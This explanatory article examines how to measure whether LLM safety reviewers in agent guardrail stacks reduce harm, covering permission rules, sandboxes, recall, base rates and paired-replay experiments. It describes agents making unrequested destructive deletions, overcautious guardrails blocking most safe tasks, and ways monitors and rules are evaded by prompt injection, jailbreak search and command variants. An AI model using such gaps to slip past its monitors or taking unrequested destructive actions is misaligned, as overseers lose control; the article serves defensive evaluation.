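# Measuring whether LLM-based safety reviewers in guardrail stacks improve safety

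## What is an LLM safety reviewer, and where does it sit?

An LLM safety reviewer is a large language model (LLM) that checks the inputs, outputs or planned actions of another model, which may answer customers, write code or operate equipment. The reviewer labels, comments on, allows or blocks what it reads. Companies run these reviewers in chatbots and coding tools, and researchers have tried one in a simulated nuclear control room. It is hard to tell whether a reviewer reduces real harm, partly because it is almost never the only safeguard.

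The model being protected is the *guarded model*. If it can act through tools, for example by running commands or editing files, it is called an agent. The checks around it form the *guardrail stack*. Some of these are *deterministic layers*, which are checks written in code that always give the same verdict on the same input. The *safety reviewer* is another part of the stack, run by a language model called its *backing model*. A team can swap the backing model without changing anything else, so test results for a reviewer on one backing model may not hold for another. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, ran on Sonnet 4.6 when it started in March 2026. Anthropic now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and users can pick another model.

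### One request through the stack

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. A branch is a separate line of work, and branches exist both on the developer's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic has logged a very similar incident internally. Claude Code's layers are an example of how a guardrail stack handles such a command.

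The input check comes first. Before the agent reads the list of branches, a probe scans it for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or tool result to divert the agent from the user's task. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text but still passes it to the agent. In this case there is no attacker, and the list contains no injected instructions.

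Fixed permission rules check the command next, and either allow it, deny it or stop to ask a person. A deny rule that matched the deletion would block it before the reviewer saw it. But these rules match the command as the agent wrote it, so they can miss a variant that does the same thing. In Anthropic's example, a rule that asks for confirmation before any command beginning with `git push` misses `git -C <dir> push`. In the deletion example, assume the developer has written no rule that matches.

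The command now reaches the reviewer, which sees the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer, and tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. The reviewer should block this deletion because the request was vague, the action is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only local branches. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

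If the reviewer had let the command through, the last layer would have been the execution sandbox, provided the developer had switched it on. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach. It would reliably stop a command from wiping files outside the project, but it would probably not stop this one. Anthropic explains that the network filter decides by server name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. If the shared server is on the approved list, the filter cannot distinguish deleting a branch there from downloading one.

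Other products put the layers in a different order. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent works freely inside a sandbox and the reviewer sees only requests to go outside it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The code editor Cursor first checks a list of pre-approved commands, then tries the sandbox, and sends whatever is left to its reviewer, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*. These reviewers therefore face different mixes of easy and hard cases, and their catch rates are not directly comparable.

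### Why add a language model

Fixed rules cannot account for intent or context. For example, a force-push overwrites the history on the shared server. Under Anthropic's settings, a user authorises it by writing "force-push this branch" but not by writing "clean up the repo". The command could be identical in both cases, so a rule that checks only the command cannot distinguish them. The destination also matters, because sending code to a public repository can leak it, even though sending the same code to the team's private repository is routine.

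A person could make these distinctions, and for a while coding agents relied on people to do so. But people tire of being asked, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer could want to run, harmful or not.

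Using an LLM reviewer sacrifices repeatability. Trębacz and colleagues say their system gives up determinism for expressivity, and Cursor tells users to treat its reviewer as a convenience, not a security boundary. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, argued in March 2026 that AI-based protections are non-deterministic by nature, and that he would prefer a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. His case is strong for limits of that kind, because a sandbox enforces them the same way every time. The branch deletion is harder for his position, because the dangerous command goes to a server the agent has good reason to contact.

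### Classifier, advisor, approver

Reviewers do three different jobs. A *classifier* labels text. An *advisor* comments on a request or a plan and leaves the decision to the guarded model. An *approver* decides whether a specific action can run.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, write down the difference between the first two. Let *x* be the user's prompt and *f* the guarded model, so that the unreviewed answer is *f*(*x*). A classifier *g* gives *x* one label from a list: "safe", or one of several risks. In what they call hard gating, the label "safe" lets *f*(*x*) through, and any other label replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. An advisor instead returns a label *c* and a short explanation *e*. The stack puts both in front of the prompt, and the guarded model answers the longer text:

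*y* = *f*([*c*; *e*] ‖ *x*)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text. They call this soft gating. The guarded model always answers, but it answers with the warning in view. Huang and colleagues prefer this arrangement because a cautious classifier can overrule the guarded model's own policy and refuse legitimate requests.

Strictly speaking, a classifier only produces a label. The stack can use that label to trigger a refusal, a warning or a log entry. People in the field use these terms loosely. Anthropic calls the reviewer in Claude Code a classifier, but it is an approver in the sense used here because it can stop a command.

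The classifiers came first. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described OpenAI's system for detecting sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment in text. In December 2023, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta argued in *Llama Guard* that such moderation tools suited chatbots poorly because they did not distinguish the risk in a user's question from the risk in the model's answer, each enforced one fixed policy, developers could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. The team trained a language model with seven billion parameters on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard takes a written policy and the conversation as input and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", plus the categories violated, so a developer can change the policy by rewriting the instructions.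 Reviewers of actions reached the main coding agents in 2026, with Anthropic's auto mode in March, OpenAI's Auto-review in April, and Cursor's version the same year. In August, Anthropic switched its reviewer on by default for most individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

### How much authority the reviewer has

A reviewer's judgement matters only as far as the stack acts on it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, built a test in which attackers send messages to a team of LLM operators running a simulated nuclear plant. One member of the team is a safety advisor, and the experimenters can set its authority to one of four levels:

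- **None.** The advisor is absent.
- **Advice only.** It reports its view but cannot stop anything.
- **Overridable veto.** It can stop an action, but the senior operator can overrule it by recording a reason.
- **Final veto.** Nobody on the team can overrule it.

In the branch deletion example, the outcome depends on the reviewer's authority, even if any reviewer present correctly judges that the developer did not ask for the deletion. With no reviewer, the agent deletes the branches. If the reviewer can only advise, the agent reads the objection but may ignore it, so the outcome depends as much on the guarded model as on the reviewer. An overridable veto holds the deletion until someone with the power to overrule it steps in, which also gives an attacker another person or model to manipulate. A final veto saves the branches. However, if the reviewer misjudged a request for a deletion the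 developer really wanted, a final veto would block that too, and the developer would have to delete the branches outside the system.

Shipped products mix these levels. Claude Code's reviewer has two lists of prohibitions, and a user's explicit instruction can override one list but not the other. In Codex, a user can approve a blocked action for a single retry, but the retry goes back through the reviewer, which can block it again.

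A reviewer with final authority can still make mistakes. The prohibitions that a Claude Code user cannot clear are written in ordinary English, and a language model has to recognise when one applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic directs administrators to a deny rule in the permission system, which acts before the reviewer sees anything. NRT-Bench also has a deterministic layer, in which code assigns each proposed action a level of authority based on the type of action, the part of the plant it affects and the plant's current state. An attacker who persuades an operator to describe a dangerous action as routine therefore doesn't change its level.

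### Attacks, and how to count them

Besides prompt injection, two kinds of attack come up often. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model produce something that its training or instructions should lead it to refuse. Authority spoofing is a false claim to be, or to speak for, someone entitled to give an order or permission, such as a message falsely signed as the plant manager. The categories overlap, since text planted in a web page can also be falsely attributed to an administrator. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as when the agent deleted the branches in an attempt to help.

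The basic measures all come from counts. In this invented example, testers stage 100 attacks that each lead an agent to propose one harmful action, and mix in 1,000 harmless actions.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the reviewer flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *miss rate* is the remainder, 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags or blocks, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Company reports often call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate.

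The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that end in the harm the test defines, and it can't be calculated from the table alone. Suppose the reviewer flags 80 of 100 harmful actions, and a sandbox stops half of those that reach it. If the reviewer has a final veto, 20 harmful actions reach the sandbox and 10 do damage, so the attack success rate is 10%. If the reviewer only advises and the agent ignores 30 of its 80 warnings, 50 harmful actions reach the sandbox and 25 do damage, so the rate rises to 25% even though recall is still 80%.

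The measured attack success rate also depends on what the test counts as harm. In NRT-Bench, Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the simulated plant completely loses one of six critical safety functions. They log blocked actions, alarms and partly degraded functions, but don't count them as successes. A test that counted every unsafe sentence from an operator could produce a very different rate for the same session.

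Raising a filter's recall, the share of harmful text it catches, usually raises its false alarms too. Llama Guard's score is the probability it assigns to its first word of output, and lowering the cut-off for "unsafe" makes it flag more text, both harmful and harmless. The balance differs widely between existing filters. Huang and colleagues compared several on 8,774 prompts they had gathered to evaluate their own reviewer. The third version of Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. WildGuard, another open filter, caught 89% and wrongly flagged 8%. Which is preferable depends on how much harm misses and needless refusals do. It also depends on the guarded model, which might have refused many of the harmful prompts without a filter. Those prompts still count towards the filter's recall when it flags them.

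## What would count as an improvement in safety?

A safeguard can detect most harmful requests and still prevent little harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured both detection and harm on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One safeguard it tested was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe blocked 89% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 7% of them with no safeguard, and the probe lowered that to 3%. The paper then used a search program that kept rearranging the text around each request to get past the model and whatever safeguard was in place. Under this attack, Vicuna alone gave harmful answers 74% of the time. The probe blocked none of the new prompts, and the rate with it in place was 73%.

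Detection scores can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on an LLM agent that controls a simulated household robot, giving it 300 unsafe instructions using five jailbreak methods. Without a guardrail, 48% of the attempts ended in the physical harm the attacker wanted. With a guardrail called RoboGuard, this fell to 24%, even though the paper counted RoboGuard as failing to intervene in 82% of the attempts. The paper attributes the reduction to RoboGuard sending risky plans back for the agent to rewrite.

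In medicine, too, a test can be accurate without improving outcomes. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test with 99% accuracy that doesn't help patients because no effective treatment exists. For a safety reviewer, the outcome that matters is the difference in harm with and without it.

### The marginal effect

The *marginal effect* of a reviewer is the change in harm from adding it while everything else stays the same. To derive it, imagine running every attack in a test twice, once without the reviewer and once with it. Let *h*₀ be the attack success rate without the reviewer and *h*₁ the rate with it. Every attack falls into one of four groups, with these shares:

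| | Harm with the reviewer | No harm with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the reviewer | *h*₀(1 − *r*) | *h*₀*r* |
| No harm without the reviewer | (1 − *h*₀)*i* | (1 − *h*₀)(1 − *i*) |

Here *r* is the reviewer's *conditional recall*: of the attacks that would succeed without it, the share that it stops. The other quantity, *i*, is the rate of *induced harm*: of the attacks that would fail without the reviewer, the share that succeed because it is there. Adding up the column for harm with the reviewer gives

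*h*₁ = *h*₀(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*₀)*i*

So the reviewer reduces harm only if *h*₀*r* is larger than (1 − *h*₀)*i*. Alotaibi and Ahmed include a term equivalent to *h*₀*r* for the gain from a second safeguard, but none for induced harm.

Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks and the guarded model stops 800 by itself, so *h*₀ is 20%. The reviewer flags 900 attacks, including all of those 800, and every flag leads to a block. Its recall is 90%, but it stops only 100 of the 200 attacks that get past the model, so its conditional recall is 50%. If the reviewer induces no harm, attack success falls from 20% to 10%. A different reviewer that flagged only the 200 attacks that get past the model would have a recall of 20% but reduce attack success to zero.

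Ordinary recall puts only loose limits on conditional recall, and it becomes less informative as the guarded model improves. A reviewer with 90% recall misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks. At worst, all 100 are among the 200 that get past the model, as in the example, so conditional recall is at least 50%. If a better guarded model let only 50 attacks through, the reviewer could miss all 50 and have no effect on harm, still with 90% recall.

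In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several LLM judges and a set of 174 pattern-matching rules on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two judges, running on Anthropic's Haiku and Opus models, each missed 59 actions, a recall of 89.5%. If their errors were independent, each judge would have caught about 90% of the other's misses, but each caught only 30 of 59 (51%). The rules had slightly lower recall, 87%, but caught 52 of the 59 actions that the Opus judge missed (88%). A team already using the Opus judge would therefore have gained more by adding the rules than by adding the Haiku judge.

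Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. These results measure detection on written test cases, with no attacker adapting to the defences, and the developers had tuned the rules on part of the data. The rules missed 46 of a separate set of 87 actions, which came mostly from areas the rules were not written for.

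The measured improvement also depends on what counts as stopping an attack. One of Yang's judges, running on GPT-5.5, answered "review", meaning that a person should decide, on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those answers count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. In the formula, a "review" answer contributes to *r* only if somebody then looks at the action and refuses it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) divides a system's refusals between the guardrail and the guarded model, but a refusal by the guardrail prevents harm only where the model would have complied.

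Induced harm is easy to overlook because it comes from attacks that the system withstood before the reviewer was added. For instance, a reviewer's wrong approval might lead an agent to take an action it would otherwise have doubted. If *h*₀ = 2%, *r* = 50% and *i* = 2%, then 20 of 1,000 attacks would have succeeded without the reviewer, and the reviewer stops 10 of them. But about 20 of the 980 attacks that would have failed now succeed, so attack success rises from 2% to 2.96%.

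With the same conditional recall and *h*₀ at 20%, the reviewer makes things worse only if the induced-harm rate exceeds 12.5%. With *h*₀ at 2%, the limit is about 1%. A well-defended system therefore has little to gain from a reviewer and can tolerate very little induced harm. Axelsson raised this worry in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, asking whether combining defences might lower a computer system's overall security. Testers who replay only the attacks that succeeded without the reviewer cannot detect induced harm, because it can occur only where the attack had failed.

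All three quantities depend on the set of attacks used to measure them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a guard model with eight billion parameters cut attack success from 74% to 3% against the search program. When they switched to an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts, 19% of attacks got through.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Because most real traffic is harmless, a reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can still block more harmless actions than harmful ones. In March 2026, Anthropic published figures of 83% recall and a 0.4% false-alarm rate for Claude Code's reviewer. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer with those rates would correctly block about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, more than 99% of its blocks would be correct.

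The share of blocks or alarms that are correct is called *precision*. If π is the share of items that are harmful, *R* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is tiny, harmless items dominate, and improving recall barely helps. Axelsson applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. At a site with two intrusions and a million log records a day, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system long before its alarms were as bad as one in six.

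Tests of agent monitors mostly avoid the problem by including a much larger share of attacks than a real system would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. They then ran a published LLM monitor on recorded agent sessions. With an open backing model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of normal ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten alerts would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of normal ones, so about one in three alerts would be real at the same hijacking rate.

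A reviewer with low precision can still be useful. Axelsson was concerned with alarms that a person has to investigate, whereas an approver acts by itself. Anthropic says a wrong block in Claude Code usually leads to a single retry, and forty retries could be well worth it to prevent eight deletions or leaks. If people do have to investigate each alert, their time limits how many alerts are useful, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle.

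### When the benefit exceeds the cost

Wrong blocks are only part of the price. Every review also takes time and computing, including the reviews of harmless requests that go through. Let π now be the share of requests that are attacks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer blocks and the rest of the stack would have allowed. Let *C*ₕ be the average cost of a successful attack, *C*_b the cost of a wrong block, and *k* the average cost of delay and computing per request. Adding the reviewer is worthwhile when

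π[*h*₀*r* − (1 − *h*₀)*i*]*C*ₕ > (1 − π)*f* *C*_b + *k*

On the left is the harm avoided per request, and on the right is what it costs to avoid it.

In the example of 10,000 actions, suppose a sandbox would have stopped half of the eight harmful actions that the reviewer blocks, and the reviewer induces no harm. The reviewer then prevents four harms and makes 40 wrong blocks, so it is worth using only if each harm is more than ten times as bad as a wrong block. Running the reviews also has a downside. If one review is a hundredth as bad as a wrong block, 10,000 reviews are as bad as another 100 wrong blocks, and the required ratio rises from 10 to 35.

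This is a good reason to send the reviewer fewer actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which only 720 reached the reviewer because the rest stayed inside the sandbox. The added time also depends on the type of reviewer. On a safe household task, Wang and colleagues found that fixed rules added practically no time, small classifiers added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds, and guardrails that made more elaborate use of language models added between 8 and 23 seconds.

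Few teams can put a number on how bad a leaked password or an interrupted task is. Doctors avoid a similar problem with decision curve analysis, which starts from the level of risk at which someone would act. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A team can likewise decide how likely harm must be before it would want an action stopped. In the example with 8 correct and 40 wrong blocks, 17% of blocks are correct. If every correct block prevents a harm, and delay and computing costs are ignored, the reviewer is worth having for a team that would stop an action at a 10% risk of harm, but not for one that would accept any risk below 20%.

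The same logic applies to each decision the reviewer makes. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, use the standard rule for reviewing a patch, meaning a proposed change to code: reject it if its probability of failing is at least

*C*_FR / (*C*_FA + *C*_FR)

where *C*_FR is the cost of rejecting a good patch and *C*_FA the cost of accepting a bad one. With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If accepting a bad patch is ten times as costly, it drops to about 9%. The costs should change the threshold and leave the estimated probability alone.

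Kudum and colleagues found that LLM reviewers don't keep the two separate. They tested four reviewers on a set of patches, exactly half of which failed. When the prompt stated the ten-to-one costs, the reviewers' estimates for the same patches moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For three of the four, this was clearly more than the variation between identical runs. All four incurred higher losses than rejecting every patch would have. Applying the threshold in code to estimates the reviewers gave under equal costs reduced the losses in every case, although it meant accepting almost nothing. Rejecting everything does well when half the patches are bad, but it would be hopeless for the 10,000 actions above.

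### Choosing a baseline

Every figure so far depends on what the team would do without the reviewer. *Targeted test evaluation* lists the roles a new medical test can have: it can precede an existing test to determine who needs it, follow the existing test, replace it, or allow testing where there was none. An LLM reviewer can have any of these roles, and *h*₀ should be based on whatever the team would otherwise run.

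When a reviewer is added to an existing stack, the baseline is the same stack without the reviewer. That baseline includes the sandbox, the fixed rules and the guarded model's own refusals. Comparing against a bare model credits the reviewer with stopping attacks that other layers would have stopped.

If the reviewer replaces a person, the baseline is that person's performance. Anthropic says its reviewer is a big improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checks every action. Users accept nearly every prompt, so few are likely to be that careful. A fair test would measure how people approve actions on a normal working day. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewer than with manual approval. This is much more convenient, but they don't report how often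 human approvers catch the same dangerous actions, so the result is little evidence of which is safer.

A fixed rule is often the hardest baseline to beat on cost, since it is nearly free. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the fixed rules of a system called AgentSpec stopped 3.4% of safe instructions and left harm at 36%. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a later version of Meta's classifier, stopped 2.7% of safe instructions when it read only their text, and left harm at 20%. The language model left less harm at a slightly lower false-alarm rate, which is much stronger evidence for it than a comparison with no guardrail.

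Teams often forget that they could make an existing defence stricter instead of adding a reviewer. Suppose a filter stops 60% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and adding a reviewer raises these figures to 75% and 3%. If lowering the filter's own threshold until it wrongly blocked 3% would stop 78% of attacks, the team has paid for a second model and ended up less safe than it could have been.

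Such settings can have a very large effect. Claude Code's reviewer has a quick first stage, which Anthropic tells to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, the quick stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two stages together flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the quick stage alone would block about nine of them and about 850 harmless actions.

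### Blocking more versus judging better

Even a reviewer that blocks at random can reduce harm by blocking more. To show better judgement than an alternative, a reviewer has to stop more attacks *at the same false-alarm rate*. Wang and colleagues' results, averaged over the five jailbreak methods with GPT-4o as the agent's model, show how much this matters. The last column of the table estimates the harm rate that would remain if each guardrail blocked at random with the same false-alarm rate. It is the unguarded harm rate, 48%, multiplied by the share of safe instructions that the guardrail leaves alone.

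| Guardrail | Unsafe instructions stopped | Safe instructions stopped | Harm rate | Harm rate with random blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48% | – |
| AgentSpec | 20% | 3% | 36% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | 60% | 3% | 20% | 46% |
| RoboSafe | 93% | 91% | 6% | 4% |

RoboSafe has by far the lowest harm rate, but it stops safe instructions almost as often as unsafe ones, and random blocking would have done at least as well. With RoboSafe in place, the robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, down from 65%. The comparison is rough, because RoboSafe checks individual actions and the robot may have done part of a task before RoboSafe stops it. Still, Llama Guard's results are much better evidence that it can tell safe instructions from unsafe ones, even though it let through more than three times as much harm.

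Matching false-alarm rates is difficult because some reviewers have no useful setting to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers and produces scores that are zero or one 99.8% of the time. When the researchers held it to a 1% false-alarm rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A threshold that works on one set of harmless requests can also fail on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail using thresholds that produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. When the request templates and the format of the source material changed, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Similarly, Alotaibi and Ahmed set their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, but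 that rate did not hold for other harmless prompts.

False alarms also build up across a stack, because a false alarm in any one layer is enough to block a request. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each of their seven safeguards alone and estimated from the results that the full stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests. When they ran the full stack, it refused 83%. Testers therefore need to match false-alarm rates for the complete stack, using harmless requests that were not used to set the thresholds.

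## Which experiments can show that a reviewer helps?

To measure a reviewer's marginal effect, testers run the same attacks with and without the reviewer. Keeping everything else the same is hard, because details that people don't usually consider part of the defence can change the results as much as a defence does.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) shows how an incidental change can alter results on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a public test with 400 cases in which an agent finds an attacker's tool among its normal ones. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, twice and changed only the hash seed, an arbitrary number that Python normally picks afresh each time a program starts. The result changed in 59 of the 400 cases. The seed determined the order in which ASB listed the tools, and some agents tend to choose whichever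 tool comes first. Sorting the list by name put every attacker tool first, because ASB capitalises those names, and 193 attacks succeeded. With the order reversed, 118 succeeded. A developer who reordered the tool list while installing a reviewer could easily mistake the effect of the new order for the effect of the reviewer.

### Crossing the reviewer with the models

A reviewer may help one guarded model and do nothing for another, and its judgement also depends on its backing model. To separate the two influences, a team has to vary them independently. Two guarded models, A and B, and two backing models, X and Y, make six configurations, since a stack without a reviewer has no backing model. The attack success rates in this grid are invented:

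| | No reviewer | Reviewer on X | Reviewer on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model A | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Guarded model B | 20% | 20% | 25% |

The *main effect* of a reviewer is its effect averaged over the guarded models. When the reviewer runs on X, it lowers attack success by 10 points for A and by nothing for B, so its main effect is a fall of 5 points. The *interaction* is the difference between those two effects, which is 10 points. When the reviewer runs on Y, its main effect is zero, even though it lowers attack success by 5 points for A and raises it by 5 points for B. For a team that uses model B, the relevant result is in B's row, not the average.

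If the team had tested only A with X and B with Y, perhaps because it buys each pair from the same company, it would have seen a fall of 10 points and a rise of 5 but could not have told whether the guarded model or the backing model caused the difference. The control-room benchmark by Lee and colleagues has this limitation because its safety advisor always runs on the same model as the operators it advises.

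*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem with LLM judges, which many tests use to decide whether a response is harmful. In one experiment, three judge models received differently worded instructions. GLM-5, which received the third version of every prompt, rated 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% and 8.6% for the other two. But when Zhang gave all the wordings to a single judge, the third versions generally produced the highest rates, so GLM-5 may be no stricter than the other models.

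Even a deterministic layer may need testing with more than one guarded model. *ChannelGuard* (2026) proves that its text filter gives the same verdict on a given string whichever model the agent runs on, but it also points out that the agent's model affects which strings reach the filter.

Every configuration also needs to be tested on harmless tasks, both to count false alarms and to check whether attacks fail only because the agent has stopped working. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that wraps the user's task in a warning. It lowered attack success on the model Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 25 points, but in 69% of the attacks it stopped, the agent had used no tools. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence cut completion of the user's own task from 50.5% to 17%. If attack success had been the only measure, the defence would have looked like a large gain in safety.

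### Replaying the same attacks

In a *paired replay*, testers record a set of attacks and run every attack against each configuration. Each attack then has a result with the reviewer and a result without it, so testers can sort the attacks directly into the four groups from the marginal-effect calculation.

*McNemar's test* uses only the attacks whose outcome changed when the reviewer was added. If the reviewer made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods tried on 20 problems. The methods agree on 11 problems and differ on nine, of which the new method gets eight right and the old method gets one. A fair coin tossed nine times would split at least that unevenly about 3.9% of the time, just under the conventional 5% threshold for statistical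 significance.

The test can't reach the 5% level unless at least six outcomes change, which a small sample may not provide. If only five change, the result falls short even when all five favour the reviewer, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

Pairing helps because some attacks are hard for almost any model to resist and others are easy. Comparing results on the same attack with and without the reviewer removes that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper on the statistics of model testing, calls this a "free" reduction in error and gives an example in which it lowers the variance by a third.

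A replay can make a useless reviewer look effective if testers use only attacks that have already succeeded. Suppose each attack succeeds half the time, and testers keep only those that succeeded when first run without the reviewer. If they replay these attacks with a useless reviewer in place, about half will fail, and the reviewer will appear to have stopped them. Testers should therefore rerun the same attacks without the reviewer and use those results for comparison, rather than the results they used to select the attacks.

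A replay also keeps only the attacker's side of a conversation fixed. If the reviewer blocks an action in the second turn, the agent may try something else. The attacker's recorded third message may then no longer make sense, whereas a live attacker would change it.

### How many attacks are enough

Suppose a team expects a reviewer to halve attack success from 20% to 10%, and uses separate, independent attack sessions for each arm of the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁ at the 5% level, it needs about this many sessions per arm:

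*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 sessions per arm and 400 in total.

Paired replay, which runs each attack once with the reviewer and once without it, can require far fewer runs. If the reviewer prevents 10% of all attacks from succeeding and causes none to succeed, roughly 80 attacks are enough. If 15% of outcomes improve and 5% get worse, the net fall in successful attacks is the same, but the team needs about 160 attacks. Random variation between runs also raises the number needed, because it changes outcomes in both directions.

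Detecting an interaction takes far more sessions than detecting a single difference. The 10-point interaction in the grid above is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the errors in four attack success rates instead of two. This roughly doubles the variance, so each configuration needs about 400 sessions instead of 200. With four configurations instead of two, the total is 1,600 sessions, four times the original. A 5-point interaction would take about 6,400. An experiment just large enough to show that a reviewer works is therefore usually much too small to show that it works equally well with a new model.

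All of this assumes that the sessions are independent. Running one scenario ten times gives less information than running ten different scenarios once, because the repeats tend to have the same result. If each scenario has *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of trials is the actual number divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 72 scenarios, 10 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 720 sessions provide as much information as about 131 independent ones. Running each scenario 100 times would raise that number only to about 143. Writing 72 more scenarios and running all 144 once would be slightly better, giving 144 independent sessions.

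Real tests can be worse than this. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, ran 36 tasks 13 times each. Its divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With a divisor of 12.4, the 468 runs give about as much information as 38 independent runs. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test three times as wide.

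Repelated runs are still useful because they show how much results vary when nothing has changed. Bounite and Iklassov sent the same test cases twice to two commercial models, and 13.8% of outcomes changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. A team can measure this variation in its own stack by running the version without the reviewer twice. Averaging over repeats also makes small effects easier to detect. Bounite and Iklassov added an artificial 3-point defence effect to results from Llama-3.1-8B. McNemar's test on one run per arm detected it 29.5% of the time, while a test based on six runs per arm, each with a different random tool order, detected it every time.

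The test should run the reviewer at the same temperature as the product does. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against lowering it to remove the variation, unless the team wants to study the low temperature itself, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the overall error.

Even if every attack in an experiment fails, the true success rate may not be zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. After 60 failed attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, and after 300 it could be 1%. Showing that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

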